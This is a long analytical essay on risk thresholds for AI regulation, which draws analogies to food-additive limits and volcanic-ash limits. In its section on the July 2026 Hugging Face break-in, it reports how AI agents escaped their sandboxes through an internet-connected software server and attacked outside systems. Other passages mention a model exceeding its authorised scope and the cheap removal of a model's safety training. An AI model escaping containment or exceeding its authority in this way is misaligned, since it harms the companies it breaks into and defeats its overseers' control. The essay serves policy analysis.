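Some chemical rules ignore exposure. The Delaney Clause, an American law of 1958, bans food additives at any dose if they cause cancer in people or animals. Under this law, the Food and Drug Administration withdrew its authorisation for the dye Red No. 3 in food in January 2025 because large amounts had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said the dye doesn't cause cancer in humans in the same way, but the law made that irrelevant. The European Union's pesticide law is slightly more flexible, barring known or presumed carcinogens as ingredients unless people's exposure to them is negligible.

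Other rules allow a substance up to a certain dose. Regulators typically find the largest dose that causes no visible harm in animals, divide it by 100 as a safety margin, and permit anything below the result. A ban based on hazard alone is easier to enforce and doesn't require estimating how much of the substance people eat, but it also removes uses that would have hurt no one.

Both approaches need toxicity data, which many substances lack. For these, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) uses a *threshold of toxicological concern*. According to *EFSA Publishes Guidance on the TTC Approach*, an assessor needs to know only the substance's chemical structure and roughly how much of it people take in. The structure puts the substance in a class, and each class has a limit. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2019), in *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach*,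 give these values per kilogram of body weight, and the last column converts them:

| Type of substance | Daily limit per kg | Daily limit for a 70 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| May damage DNA or cause cancer | 0.0025 µg | 0.175 µg |
| Organophosphates and carbamates (many insecticides) | 0.3 µg | 21 µg |
| Class III: structure suggests toxicity, or gives no reason to presume safety | 1.5 µg | 105 µg |
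| Class II: in between | 9 µg | 630 µg |
| Class I: simple structure that suggests low toxicity | 30 µg | 2,100 µg |

The limits for the three numbered classes come from animal tests on other substances. Toxicologists took the highest harmless dose for each tested substance in a class, found the level that 95% of those doses exceeded, and divided it by 100. For Class III that level was 150 µg, so the limit is 1.5 µg. An untested substance is therefore presumed to be nearly as toxic as the worst 5% of its class.

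Suppose adults eat 70 µg a day of an untested Class III flavouring, or 1 µg per kilogram of body weight. That is below the limit, so harm is unlikely. If the flavouring becomes popular and intake doubles, it crosses the limit, even though nobody has learned anything new about its toxicity. Crossing the limit leads to a fuller assessment rather than a ban. IFST's *EFSA launches a public consultation on threshold of toxicological concern approach* reports that the method cannot be used where EU law requires toxicity data, so a company cannot use it to avoid required testing.

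A similar screen would be attractive for AI, with light checks for models that have few users and tools. The rule's structure would carry over, but EFSA's numerical limits would not, because they are based on tests of hundreds of related substances and no such record exists for AI models. The method also excludes some groups, such as substances resembling the mould poison aflatoxin, because they can be dangerous in tiny amounts. Nobody can yet tell from an AI model's design whether it belongs in a comparable group.

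### From avoiding all ash to measuring it

Until 2010, aviation treated volcanic ash much as the Delaney Clause treats carcinogens. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, told aircraft to avoid ash "regardless of ash concentration", according to the Civil Aviation Authority's *A history of ash and aviation*. The agency had good reason, since ash had stopped several engines on a British Airways flight over Indonesia in 1982. The rule was also easy to follow, because aircraft could usually fly round the cloud.

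On 14 April 2010 the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began sending ash over some of the world's busiest airspace, where aircraft had no room to fly round it. Airlines cancelled about 100,000 flights. Even a ban on all ash needed a numerical threshold, because forecasters had to draw the edge of the cloud somewhere. At a conference covered by FlightGlobal, Padhraic Kelleher of the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), the British regulator, said the no-fly zone began at a predicted 0.2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre, and that the authority didn't know whether aircraft could tolerate more.

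The CAA conceded in its briefing *Volcanic Ash* (2010) that no hard scientific evidence supported zero tolerance, and it set out to gather some. A research aircraft measured the ash while commercial jets without passengers flew behind it, and engineers inspected the jets' engines before and after. On 20 April the manufacturers accepted a limit of 2 mg, ten times the old boundary, and British airspace reopened that night. Aircraft could fly normally below 0.2 mg and with extra inspections between 0.2 and 2 mg. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, added a buffer of 60 nautical miles around the no-fly zone. The CAA dropped the buffer on 10 May, after two more weeks of data. FlightGlobal reported that the British and Irish authorities then doubled the limit to 4 mg, with restrictions on flying time between 2 and 4 mg.

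*COV6 Ash Forum Summary*, a record of a scientists' meeting, attributes the change in ash limits to both the monitoring flights and pressure from airlines. AIN's *Volcanic ash imposing new layer ops mx concerns* (2010) credits British Airways with breaking the deadlock by launching 26 aircraft towards Britain while its airspace was closed. According to Airport Technology, researchers at University College London called the new limits ad hoc, arbitrary and scientifically unjustified.

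Decision-makers relied on a Rolls-Royce chart that placed two famous engine failures, in 1982 and 1989, at about 2,000 mg of ash per cubic metre. Clarkson, Majewicz and Mack (2016), in *A re-evaluation of the 2010 quantitative understanding*, later concluded that 200 mg was more plausible. By that estimate, the 2 mg limit was a hundredth of the concentration in those failures, rather than a thousandth as people had believed. The safety margin was still wide enough that the error did no apparent harm. The CAA's briefing mentions no reports of engine damage in the weeks after reopening, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a Rolls-Royce executive told the same conference that most engines supposed to have met ash hadn't met any.

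Engineers have since begun to count time as well as concentration:

dose = concentration × time in the ash

Clarkson and Simpson, in *Maximising Airspace Use During Volcanic Eruptions*, estimate that about 50 minutes at 2 mg of ash per cubic metre should not endanger a flight. If damage depends only on the total amount of ash that enters the engine, as their formula assumes, an aircraft could also spend 25 minutes at 4 mg or 10 minutes at 10 mg. Very few of the roughly 239 known ash encounters have usable figures for both concentration and time.

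Concentration limits are nevertheless becoming routine. ICAO's *Quantitative Volcanic Ash Concentration Information* (2026) describes forecasts that the London and Toulouse ash centres have provided since November 2025, with boundaries at 0.2, 2, 5 and 10 mg per cubic metre. Regulators were able to raise the ash limit for aviation within a week because a small exposure was safe and informative. Engineers could fly a jet through thin ash and then inspect the engine.

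### Prudent avoidance

Nobody could find a safe dose for the magnetic fields from power lines. Some studies had linked the fields to childhood leukaemia, but it was unclear whether the fields caused it. In 1989 Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University proposed *prudent avoidance*, which meant looking systematically for ways to keep people out of the fields and adopting those that were worth their cost given how little was known. Colorado's utility regulator later wrote this into its rules, with examples including routing lines away from houses, schools and hospitals, building taller towers and burying cables.

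Under prudent avoidance, a utility should route a new power line past five houses instead of 200 if doing so adds only 1% to the cost. The principle wouldn't require moving an existing line away from 200 houses, which would cost far more. It sets no numerical limit, so nobody has to present a guess as science, but this also means no finding can trigger a pause. It is better suited to design choices, such as which tools an AI agent gets by default.

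### Reach in law and staged access

EU law already uses reach as a threshold. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties. The AI Act uses reach alongside its compute threshold for general-purpose models. Annex XIII lists criteria the European Commission should consider when deciding whether a model poses systemic risk. One is a high impact on the EU market because of the model's reach, which the law presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Other criteria include the number of registered end users, for which the annex gives no figure, and the model's autonomy and tools. If the Commission designates a model, its provider has the same testing and reporting duties as the provider of a model above the compute threshold.

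Registered business users are easy to count, but their number is a crude measure of exposure. A firm where one employee tries the model counts the same as a firm that connects it to a million customers. The count is zero for a model used only inside the company that developed it, and it may be zero for a model with public weights, which is the hardest kind to withdraw.

A developer can also increase exposure in stages and watch for incidents. If *n* people use a system for a month without an incident, the monthly chance of an incident per user is probably below 3/*n*, because a chance that high would produce a month without incidents only about 5% of the time. After such a month with 1,000 users, the chance could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, expanding to 10,000 users would lead to about 30 incidents in the next month, while expanding to a million would lead to about 3,000.

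Staged release works for harms that are common, visible and small. A trial with 1,000 users would almost certainly miss a disaster that one user in ten million causes, and some disasters are unacceptable even once. The developer must also be able to reverse a stage. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four steps in 2019, from the smallest version to the largest. Because it published the weights each time, it could hold back the larger versions but could not recall those it had already released.

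Vetted access limits who can use a model, as when OpenAI reserved Astra's full cyber abilities for a small group of testers. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a model to attack somebody. Opening it to a million people would add 100 attackers on average, while giving it to 1,000 security professionals would add 0.1, even if they were no more honest than everyone else. However, hospitals and small firms without vetted staff couldn't use the model to find their own weaknesses. Vetting users also doesn't protect against a model that attacks without anyone asking it to.

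### Effective compute-at-risk

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a score for models that developers use internally, which rules about products mostly miss. The inspiration is banking, where riskier loans require a bank to have more capital. The score is:

effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*

*C* is the effective compute used in training. *A* is autonomy and *R* is reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The most autonomous system in the industry so far sets the 1 for *A*, and the most widely deployed model sets it for *R*. Since *C* is a rough stand-in for capability, the score partly measures capability as well as exposure.

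Mehta's example is a fictional research agent, Model X, with about 400 users inside its company. Training it took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. It has many tools and a lasting memory but can't deploy code by itself, so *A* is 0.70. It can write to a software pipeline that feeds the company's products, so *R* is 0.15, higher than for a fully isolated model. Multiplying the number of training operations by *A* and *R* gives 3.15 × 10²⁵.

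But the company has disclosed only some of the details, so the plausible range is 0.55 to 0.85 for *A* and 0.10 to 0.25 for *R*. The regulator uses the top of each range, which raises the score to 6.4 × 10²⁵. The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵, so Model X is in it only because the company withheld details. This gives companies that want a lower score a reason to disclose more.

Model X also falls short on independent testing and on how consistently it behaves under pressure. The company must therefore limit the model's network access, stop it writing to the pipeline and add no users or tools until outsiders have evaluated it. Work on the model can continue under these limits. Mehta describes all the thresholds as illustrative and accepts that such scores could give false assurance if nobody tests them in practice.

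Measuring reach against the industry leader causes a problem that Mehta treats as an advantage. If a competitor doubles the reach of the most widely deployed model, Model X's *R* halves, its cautious score falls to 3.2 × 10²⁵, and it leaves the strictest tier, even though the model hasn't changed. A relative scale may help a regulator compare companies, but if it were used to trigger restrictions, every company's exposure could grow together without triggering any.

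### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how far actual exposure can differ from what a developer intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents responsible ran in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers. In many training environments, the company had not enabled internet access or communication between agents. But the sandboxes could fetch software from an internal server, Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

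| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left a note on Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent got Artifactory to send internet requests on its behalf |
| 4–8 July | Heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory; OpenAI rebuilt it, and agents got back online |
| 9 July | An agent broke into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform |
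| 11 July | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |

The alert came 54 days after the first unintended internet access. A team at OpenAI had noticed some of this activity in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such warning signs. The account of May and June is largely OpenAI's own. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the independent reviewers, METR and Redwood Research, to look only at the period from 7 to 13 July.

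The model behind most of the attack had no outside users, so it would have received the least scrutiny under a threshold based on customer numbers, even though it ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI had left them out because it wanted to see what the model could do. The company later found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test.

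Mehta's formula has the same weakness if someone enters the intended reach as *R*. When *R* is near zero, the score is near zero however capable the model is. Mehta foresees this and suggests two remedies. First, the regulator recalculates the score whenever a system's reach changes, though this would have been little help while nobody in charge knew the reach had changed. Second, any model above a certain capability gets a small minimum value for *R*, even in a sandbox.

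Mehta doesn't say how small the minimum should be. If Model X were fully isolated and the minimum were 0.02, its cautious score would be about 5 × 10²⁴, a tenth of what the strictest tier requires. The minimum would have to be about 0.2 to put the model in that tier, more than the 0.15 Mehta assigns to the version connected to a production pipeline. A small minimum would therefore stop a regulator from treating the model as harmless, but it wouldn't trigger the strictest controls.

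One way to choose the minimum is to base it on the chance of escape, *p*:

*R* = (1 − *p*) × reach if the sandbox holds + *p* × reach if it fails

If reach is 0 inside the sandbox and 1 outside it, *R* equals *p*. A minimum of 0.02 then means a 2% chance of escape. That figure would be hard to defend for a similar model in a similar sandbox, because OpenAI's agents got out in May and again in July, after the company had rebuilt the server.

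The score should also reflect what a system is connected to, whatever its developer intended. Model X gets a higher *R* because it can write to a pipeline that other systems use. Similarly, a sandbox is not isolated if it can send requests to a server with internet access. OpenAI knew about that connection, though not about all the flaws that made it exploitable. Using an offline server stocked with approved software would have been a form of prudent avoidance. It would have been less convenient, and the agents might have found another way out, but it would have closed the route they used. OpenAI says it has since built controls to prevent a single compromised workload from opening a path to the internet by itself.

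## Comparing and combining the two kinds of threshold

Capability tests don't measure a system's reach, so a regulator needs a count of users when the danger builds up as people use the system. When the danger comes from building a stronger system, the regulator needs a capability test, because a count of users doesn't measure what a system can do.

### State hazard and step hazard

Living on a flood plain is a *state hazard* because the risk comes from being there, and ten years carry about twice the risk of five. Crossing a minefield is a *step hazard* because the risk comes from each stride, and waiting between strides doesn't change it. *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, traces the distinction to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state hazard and AI as perhaps the clearest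 example of a step hazard.

AI arguably involves both. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) treats the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world as a state hazard, because every extra month gives the model more chances to act against its developer's intentions. The step hazard is the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties. Small monthly hazards add up, so at 1% a month, the chance of a catastrophe within a year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

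The speed of progress affects the two differently. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, calculate state risk by multiplying the hazard at each level of technology by the time spent there. Moving through a dangerous stretch twice as fast therefore halves its state risk. For step hazard, they let the danger per year rise with some power, *ζ*, of the speed. If safety policy stays the same, then:

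total step risk over a stretch of progress ∝ speed^(*ζ* − 1)

When *ζ* is 1, speed does not change the total, as in the minefield. When it is 2, doubling the speed doubles the total, as might happen if hurried developers skipped tests. When it is 0.5, doubling the speed cuts the total by 29%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that where the danger comes from technologies that already exist, slowing all technology down usually lowers the odds of long-term survival or leaves them unchanged. In a revised version of the paper, they add that the growth rate with the least risk "may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2025). Their argument is about speeding up every technology together, not about AI getting ahead of the research that makes it safe, so it doesn't rule out thresholds in general. They also say that it is no argument against regulating the *use* of risky technologies, which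 is what an exposure-based threshold does. Limiting the number of users reduces the hazard per month without prolonging the period of risk.

A pause in AI development prolongs other state hazards, such as engineered pandemics, that better AI might reduce. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, reports that he considers such hazards low compared with the step risk from AI. The notes also include a counter-argument based on the absence of any sign of alien civilisations, which suggests that something may usually stop them from spreading through space. The obstacle is probably not hostile AI, because an AI that had replaced its makers could still spread, so humanity may yet have to face it. This argument infers a lot from little evidence, but it is a reason not to treat a pause as free of risk.

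### Two invented systems

Exposure limits suit harm that builds up with use, and proximity limits suit harm that a single training run could bring. The difference is easiest to see with two systems whose numbers are entirely invented:

| | Risk of catastrophe from training it | Users | Monthly risk per user | Risk from a year of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.5% | 500 | 10⁻¹² | Negligible |
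| System B | 0.01% | 1 billion | 10⁻¹² | 1.2% |

B's yearly figure is a billion users × 10⁻¹² × 12 months. A's users would add almost nothing even if each were a thousand times as risky as one of B's.

Suppose a proximity rule blocks any training run with a step risk above 0.1%, and an exposure rule blocks any system meant for more than 100 million users. Both apply to the developer's plans, before training starts:

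| Rule | What it stops | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity only | A | 1.2% |
| Exposure only | B | 0.5% |
| Both limits must be exceeded | Neither | 1.7% |
| Either limit is enough | A and B | None from these two |

Requiring both thresholds to be met before acting is sometimes a sensible way to avoid false alarms. Suppose two tests for the same fault each raise a false alarm 10% of the time and miss 20% of real faults, and their errors are independent. Acting only when both go off cuts false alarms to 1% but raises misses to 36%. Acting when either goes off cuts misses to 4% but raises false alarms to 19%. This trade-off exists only if both tests detect the same fault. If they detect different faults, requiring both means missing most cases of each, as would happen in a household that responded only when its smoke alarm and flood sensor went off together.

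European law uses an "either" rule. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes above the compute threshold, or if the European Commission designates it on the wider criteria described earlier. The Commission advises that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. But even if a model has an enormous number of users, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of a high-impact model, so a system like B could escape designation.

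The two rules also differ in what happens if they take effect late. Stopping B after six months still prevents about half of the 1.2%, but stopping A the day after training ends prevents none of the 0.5%, because the developer has already taken the step. Stopping A early helps only if the developer then gives up the training run or makes it safer, since postponing a step leaves its risk unchanged.

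Stopping A inconveniences 500 people, while stopping B takes a product away from a billion. If B's true risk per user were a hundredth of the estimate, its yearly risk would be only 0.012%, and the exposure rule would have taken the product away to prevent very little risk. B's developer should therefore have the chance to show that the system is safer than the regulator thinks, or to add safeguards, since cutting the risk per user by 90% lowers the yearly risk as much as removing 90% of the users.

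### How the rules compare in practice

| | Proximity-based threshold | Exposure-based threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What somebody must measure | Compute, loss or test results, and the level where danger begins | Users, tools, autonomy, connections, and how fast the developer can withdraw the system |
| How early it fires | Before or during training if it uses compute or loss; later if it needs a model to test | Usually after release, as use grows |
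| How people game it | Testing half-heartedly, or choosing tests the model will fail | Splitting one product into several, or counting only the intended users |
| Typical false alarm | A capable model that is well isolated and has strong safeguards | A popular product that harms nobody |
| Typical miss | A mediocre system with vast reach, or a danger nobody tested for | A dangerous model with no outside users |
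| What it costs users | A longer wait for better models | Limits on something they already use |

An exposure threshold can take effect slowly even when users are easy to count. In October 2025, OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, far above the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) explains that it was legally unclear whether a chatbot that composes answers counts as a search engine. On 31 August 2026, the Commission decided that it does. By then the figure was 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that the Commission relied on OpenAI's own figures and gave the company until the end of December to comply.

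The time from disclosure to compliance is therefore about 14 months. In the invented example, B would accumulate a risk of 1.4% over that period. The Act's duties do at least suit harms that build up with use. According to CyberInsider, they include assessing and reducing risks to minors and to users' physical and mental well-being.

Delay matters even more if the hazard levels off as exposure grows. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the danger of extinction rises with consumption in an economy run by AI, then approaches a maximum:

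hazard = maximum × (1 − e^(−*k*(*C* − 1)))

*C* is consumption, starting at 1, and *k* is how quickly the hazard approaches its maximum. If *k* is 1, the hazard reaches 63% of the maximum when consumption reaches 2, and 98% when it reaches 5. Cutting consumption from 10 to 5 would then barely reduce the hazard. If AI use works in the same way, an exposure limit has to apply early, because halving use later would achieve little.

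### Four hazards

Many real hazards don't fit neatly into one category. Help with weapons requires both a capable model and a malicious user. The number of users adds no danger until the model can help. After that, the danger grows with the number of malicious people who have access and how long they have it. This is a state hazard, but counting users gives no warning of it because the change is in the risk per user. The trigger should therefore be proximity-based and the restriction should limit exposure, as with OpenAI's restricted release of Astra.

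Loss of control during internal training is mainly a step hazard. Compute and predictive loss are useful triggers for it because developers can check them before or during a run. But AI agents may also operate inside a company for months, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that the number of customers is a poor measure of that danger. Another trigger could be based on how many copies are running, how many hours they run and how many computers they can reach.

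Publishing a model's weights combines the two hazards, because release is a single step that creates a state nobody can end. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, point out that the developer also can no longer monitor downloaded copies or update their safeguards. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for less than $200 of computing. Tests of the original model are therefore weak evidence of how the versions people make from it will behave.

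Before publishing weights, a developer should test the model with its safeguards removed and assume that anyone might get it. The safety margin also has to cover later additions, such as better tools, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. Many models could still be released under these rules. Open weights allow private use, independent audits and cheaper research, and a US government report concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not yet justify restricting them. Models have become much more capable since then, so the report's conclusion now offers weaker support for publishing the most advanced ones.

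Society can slowly come to depend on an AI system that has no dangerous capability. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* argues that catastrophes can arise from many social weaknesses acting together, even if none of them looks catastrophic alone. Suppose hospitals, banks and water companies all come to rely on one AI system and lay off the staff who could manage without it. A proximity threshold would never fire. A user threshold might, but it would count a water company as a single customer. A better rule would count the essential services that couldn't run for a week without the system. It should fire early and require backups, because suddenly withdrawing a system that everyone depends on could cause the breakdown the rule was meant to prevent.

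### A rule with tiers

Even the "either" rule can miss a risky system. Suppose System C has a step risk of 0.09% and 90 million users, each with a monthly risk of 10⁻¹¹. It stays under both limits, but its total risk over the first year is about 1.17%, almost as high as B's. The exposure limit fails because it doesn't account for C's higher risk per user.

A tiered rule addresses this by reducing the exposure it allows as a model gets closer to a dangerous capability. In its simplest form:

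most users allowed = acceptable monthly risk / monthly risk per user

If the acceptable risk is 0.01% a month, the tiers might look like this, again with invented numbers:

| Distance from the dangerous capability | Monthly risk per user | Most users allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Far | 10⁻¹² | 100 million |
| Moderate | 10⁻¹¹ | 10 million |
| Near | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 million |
| Very near | 10⁻⁹ | 100,000 |
| At the alarm level | Unknown | Testers only, and no training of a stronger model without a review |

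B would have to shrink from a billion users to 100 million, and C from 90 million to 10 million. Each would then pose a risk of about 0.12% from a year of use. A has so few users that it stays within every numerical limit, so the rule needs the last row to stop its training run. The alarm level would be below the dangerous level by the margin calculated earlier.

Toh and Jain propose a version without numerical user limits. Small models for learning would be open to everyone, including anonymous users. Stronger models for research and business would require registration and identity checks as their capabilities increased. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, and every use would be recorded. Nobody should build or deploy a system above a further limit.

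Their scheme is also an "either" rule. It rates a system on capability, autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record, and the strictest rating decides the tier. For example, a tutoring program's educational purpose would suggest the most open tier, but if the program could also acquire computing power and launch other agents, its autonomy would push it towards the strictest.

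The main weakness of the numerical version is that nobody can measure the risk per user. By the rule of thumb for staged releases, if a billion users go a month without a catastrophe, that shows only that the monthly risk per user is probably below 3 × 10⁻⁹. Showing that it was below 10⁻¹² would take a billion users 3,000 months, or 250 years. The figures would have to come instead from capability tests and arguments about what people could do with the results, so the tenfold steps are little more than a convention.

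The limits must also apply to all companies combined. Ten developers with 100 million users each create as much exposure as one with a billion, and a developer could avoid the limit by selling the same model under ten names. A regulator could divide one allowance among all systems in a tier, though established companies would probably try to keep most of it.

### Whether such rules are too complex

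The obvious objection is that regulators couldn't enforce such a complicated rule. The Commission took ten months to apply a rule with a single number to ChatGPT, and companies could dispute each additional measurement. A complicated rule also favours large developers, who can afford the lawyers and the testing.

The usual reply is that each simple rule leaves a known gap that developers can exploit. Under a user limit alone, a company can keep its most dangerous model in-house and use it to build the next one. If the only limit is on capability, the company can release a slightly weaker model to everybody and let it access their email and bank accounts.

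This reply justifies measuring two things, but not having five tiers. An "either" rule needs only two limits and covers both of those cases. It misses C, but one extra tier would catch it, with a limit of 100 million users for models far from the dangerous capability and 10 million for those closer to it. More tiers are worth adding only if the tests can distinguish between the models. If a test can misjudge the risk per user by a factor of ten in either direction, a model that belongs in the "moderate" row could land in "far" or "near", and its developer could be allowed 100 million users or only 1 million.

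## Choosing the restriction and who may impose it

A threshold rule can trigger many measures besides a limit on the number of users. Evidence too weak to justify withdrawing a model may still justify monitoring it more closely, so the restriction and the evidence needed to trigger it have to be chosen together.

### From monitoring to withdrawal

Developers and governments have seven main responses, here roughly in order from mildest to strictest:

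| Restriction | What it can prevent | What it costs | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Misuse or misbehaviour that somebody can stop partway through | Staff time and some of the users' privacy | Easily |
| Limited features | Harm that depends on one tool or ability | Honest users lose it too | Easily |
| Vetted access | Attacks by strangers | People who can't pass the checks go without | Yes, by admitting more people |
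| Withheld release | Harm by or to outside users | Lost sales and later benefits | Yes, by releasing the model later |
| Limits on internal use | Break-ins by the developer's own agents, or a new model speeding up work on its successor | Slower research | Yes, apart from the lost time |
| Training pause | The dangers of a stronger model, while the pause lasts | Later benefits and perhaps a lost lead | Training can restart, but the lead may not return |
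| Withdrawal | Further harm from a model already in use | Disruption for everyone who relies on it | Partly, since some users will have left |

The order is approximate. A two-week training pause may bother the public less than a filter that refuses to answer biologists. A stricter measure can also fail to address the danger. Withholding a model from the public wouldn't have stopped the Hugging Face break-in, because the model behind most of it had no outside users.

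Withholding a model or vetting its users works only if the developer can keep unauthorised people out. In April 2026 Anthropic called its Mythos model too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group gained access to it the same day, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's critique of the company.

A milder measure can sometimes replace a stricter one. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers, which are programs that spot dangerous requests, improve. Better monitoring would let the company end the pause.

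### Matching the restriction to the evidence

Under the proportionality test, weaker evidence can justify measures that are less burdensome and easier to reverse. This follows from the break-even formula, in which a less burdensome measure is justified at a lower probability of disaster. Reversibility limits the harm from a false alarm because people can lift the restriction when they discover the mistake.

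There is an exception when waiting for better evidence would make it impossible to act on that evidence. Suppose a finished model has a 5% chance of being dangerous, in which case it would do $1 billion of harm, spread evenly over five years. Delaying its release by three months would cost $10 million, and tests during that delay would have an 80% chance of revealing the danger if it exists.

| Option | Expected cost |
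|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $50 million |
| Test for three months, then release | $20 million |
| Run the model on the company's own servers now, and test it meanwhile | $12 million, plus the cost of any withdrawal |

Testing first costs $20 million, half for the delay and half for dangers the tests miss. Running the model on the company's servers leads to $12 million of expected harm, $2.5 million during the tests and $9.5 million afterwards. The evidence is the same in every row, but it justifies a delay only for open weights, because the company can still withdraw the hosted version. There is a 4% chance that it will have to, so if a withdrawal cost more than $200 million, testing first would be cheaper for the hosted version too.

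In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, apply similar reasoning to government. They are unsure how dangerous automating AI research would be, and they recommend "low-regret" steps now that would do little damage if the risks proved exaggerated. In an open letter reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies ask the US government to support work on tools for slowing AI development, but they don't yet ask anyone to slow down. Without a way to check whether a data centre had stopped training, officials might be unable to enforce a pause when strong evidence arrived.

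The exception is easy to abuse, because anybody can claim that this is the last chance to act. People who invoke it should have to say what will become impossible, and when. Publishing weights clearly qualifies. Training a model usually doesn't, since the developer can restrict access to the model afterward, but it does if someone could steal the weights. Improving security before training is therefore a good reason for a short delay.

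### Withdrawing a model that people already use

Pausing an AI system before its release lets people carry on as before. Withdrawing one already in use is more disruptive, because users may have given up their old way of doing the work. For example, a clinic that laid off its receptionist after an AI model took over sorting its messages would have to find another at once.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to disable it three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had issued an export-control order barring foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from accessing Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic then switched off both models for all customers.

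Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It warns that companies whose software automatically adopts the latest model could be especially exposed. Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers had alternatives.

The reason for the order is hard to check. Anthropic said the letter gave no details, and the company understood the concern to be a way of bypassing Fable's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without a bypass. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same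 standard across the industry would halt essentially all new releases.

This account comes from the company that lost its product, and the government may have known more than it disclosed. On the public evidence, though, the order looks disproportionate. A narrow bypass justified requiring a better filter, or at most limiting access to vetted users until Anthropic had built one.

In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk, calls the order's rationale "boneheaded" but welcomes the order as proof that a government can stop an AI model. That proof is worth less if the next order is equally arbitrary. In the same discussion, Prakash Narayanan says such unstructured regulation looks selective and could make technology companies mistrust the government.

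OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was much less disruptive because the model had never been public. KTVU reported that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company said it needed to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Reuters reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Outsiders can't check those tests, but the stated reason concerns the model's own conduct, which is a better reason to withhold it than one bypass was to withdraw Fable.

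Shelving a model does not stop work on its successors. By the end of November, OpenAI had classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for self-improvement, according to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site.

With open weights, withdrawal hardly works at all, because the developer can stop only new downloads.

### Anthropic's delay and Amodei's proposed law

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei described what Anthropic was already doing and what he wanted Congress to require. The company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment. It would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by then.

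Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it in research on making future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. The aim is to slow *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod slowing a nuclear chain reaction. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports his view that even a limited delay keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately.

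The company had meanwhile moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 to follow. It had also fixed over 18,000 security issues, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious they were. Diario TI notes that Amodei presents the voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

He wants a federal law with five parts:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
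2. **Testing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside experts would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, as supervisors do in banks.
4. **A speed limit.** Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.
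5. **Pacing.** The agency would also set capability thresholds, and models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety could not go ahead.

The law would cover only frontier AI companies, and complying with it would not protect them from lawsuits. Lotz quotes Amodei's view that federal rules should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could set stricter rules.

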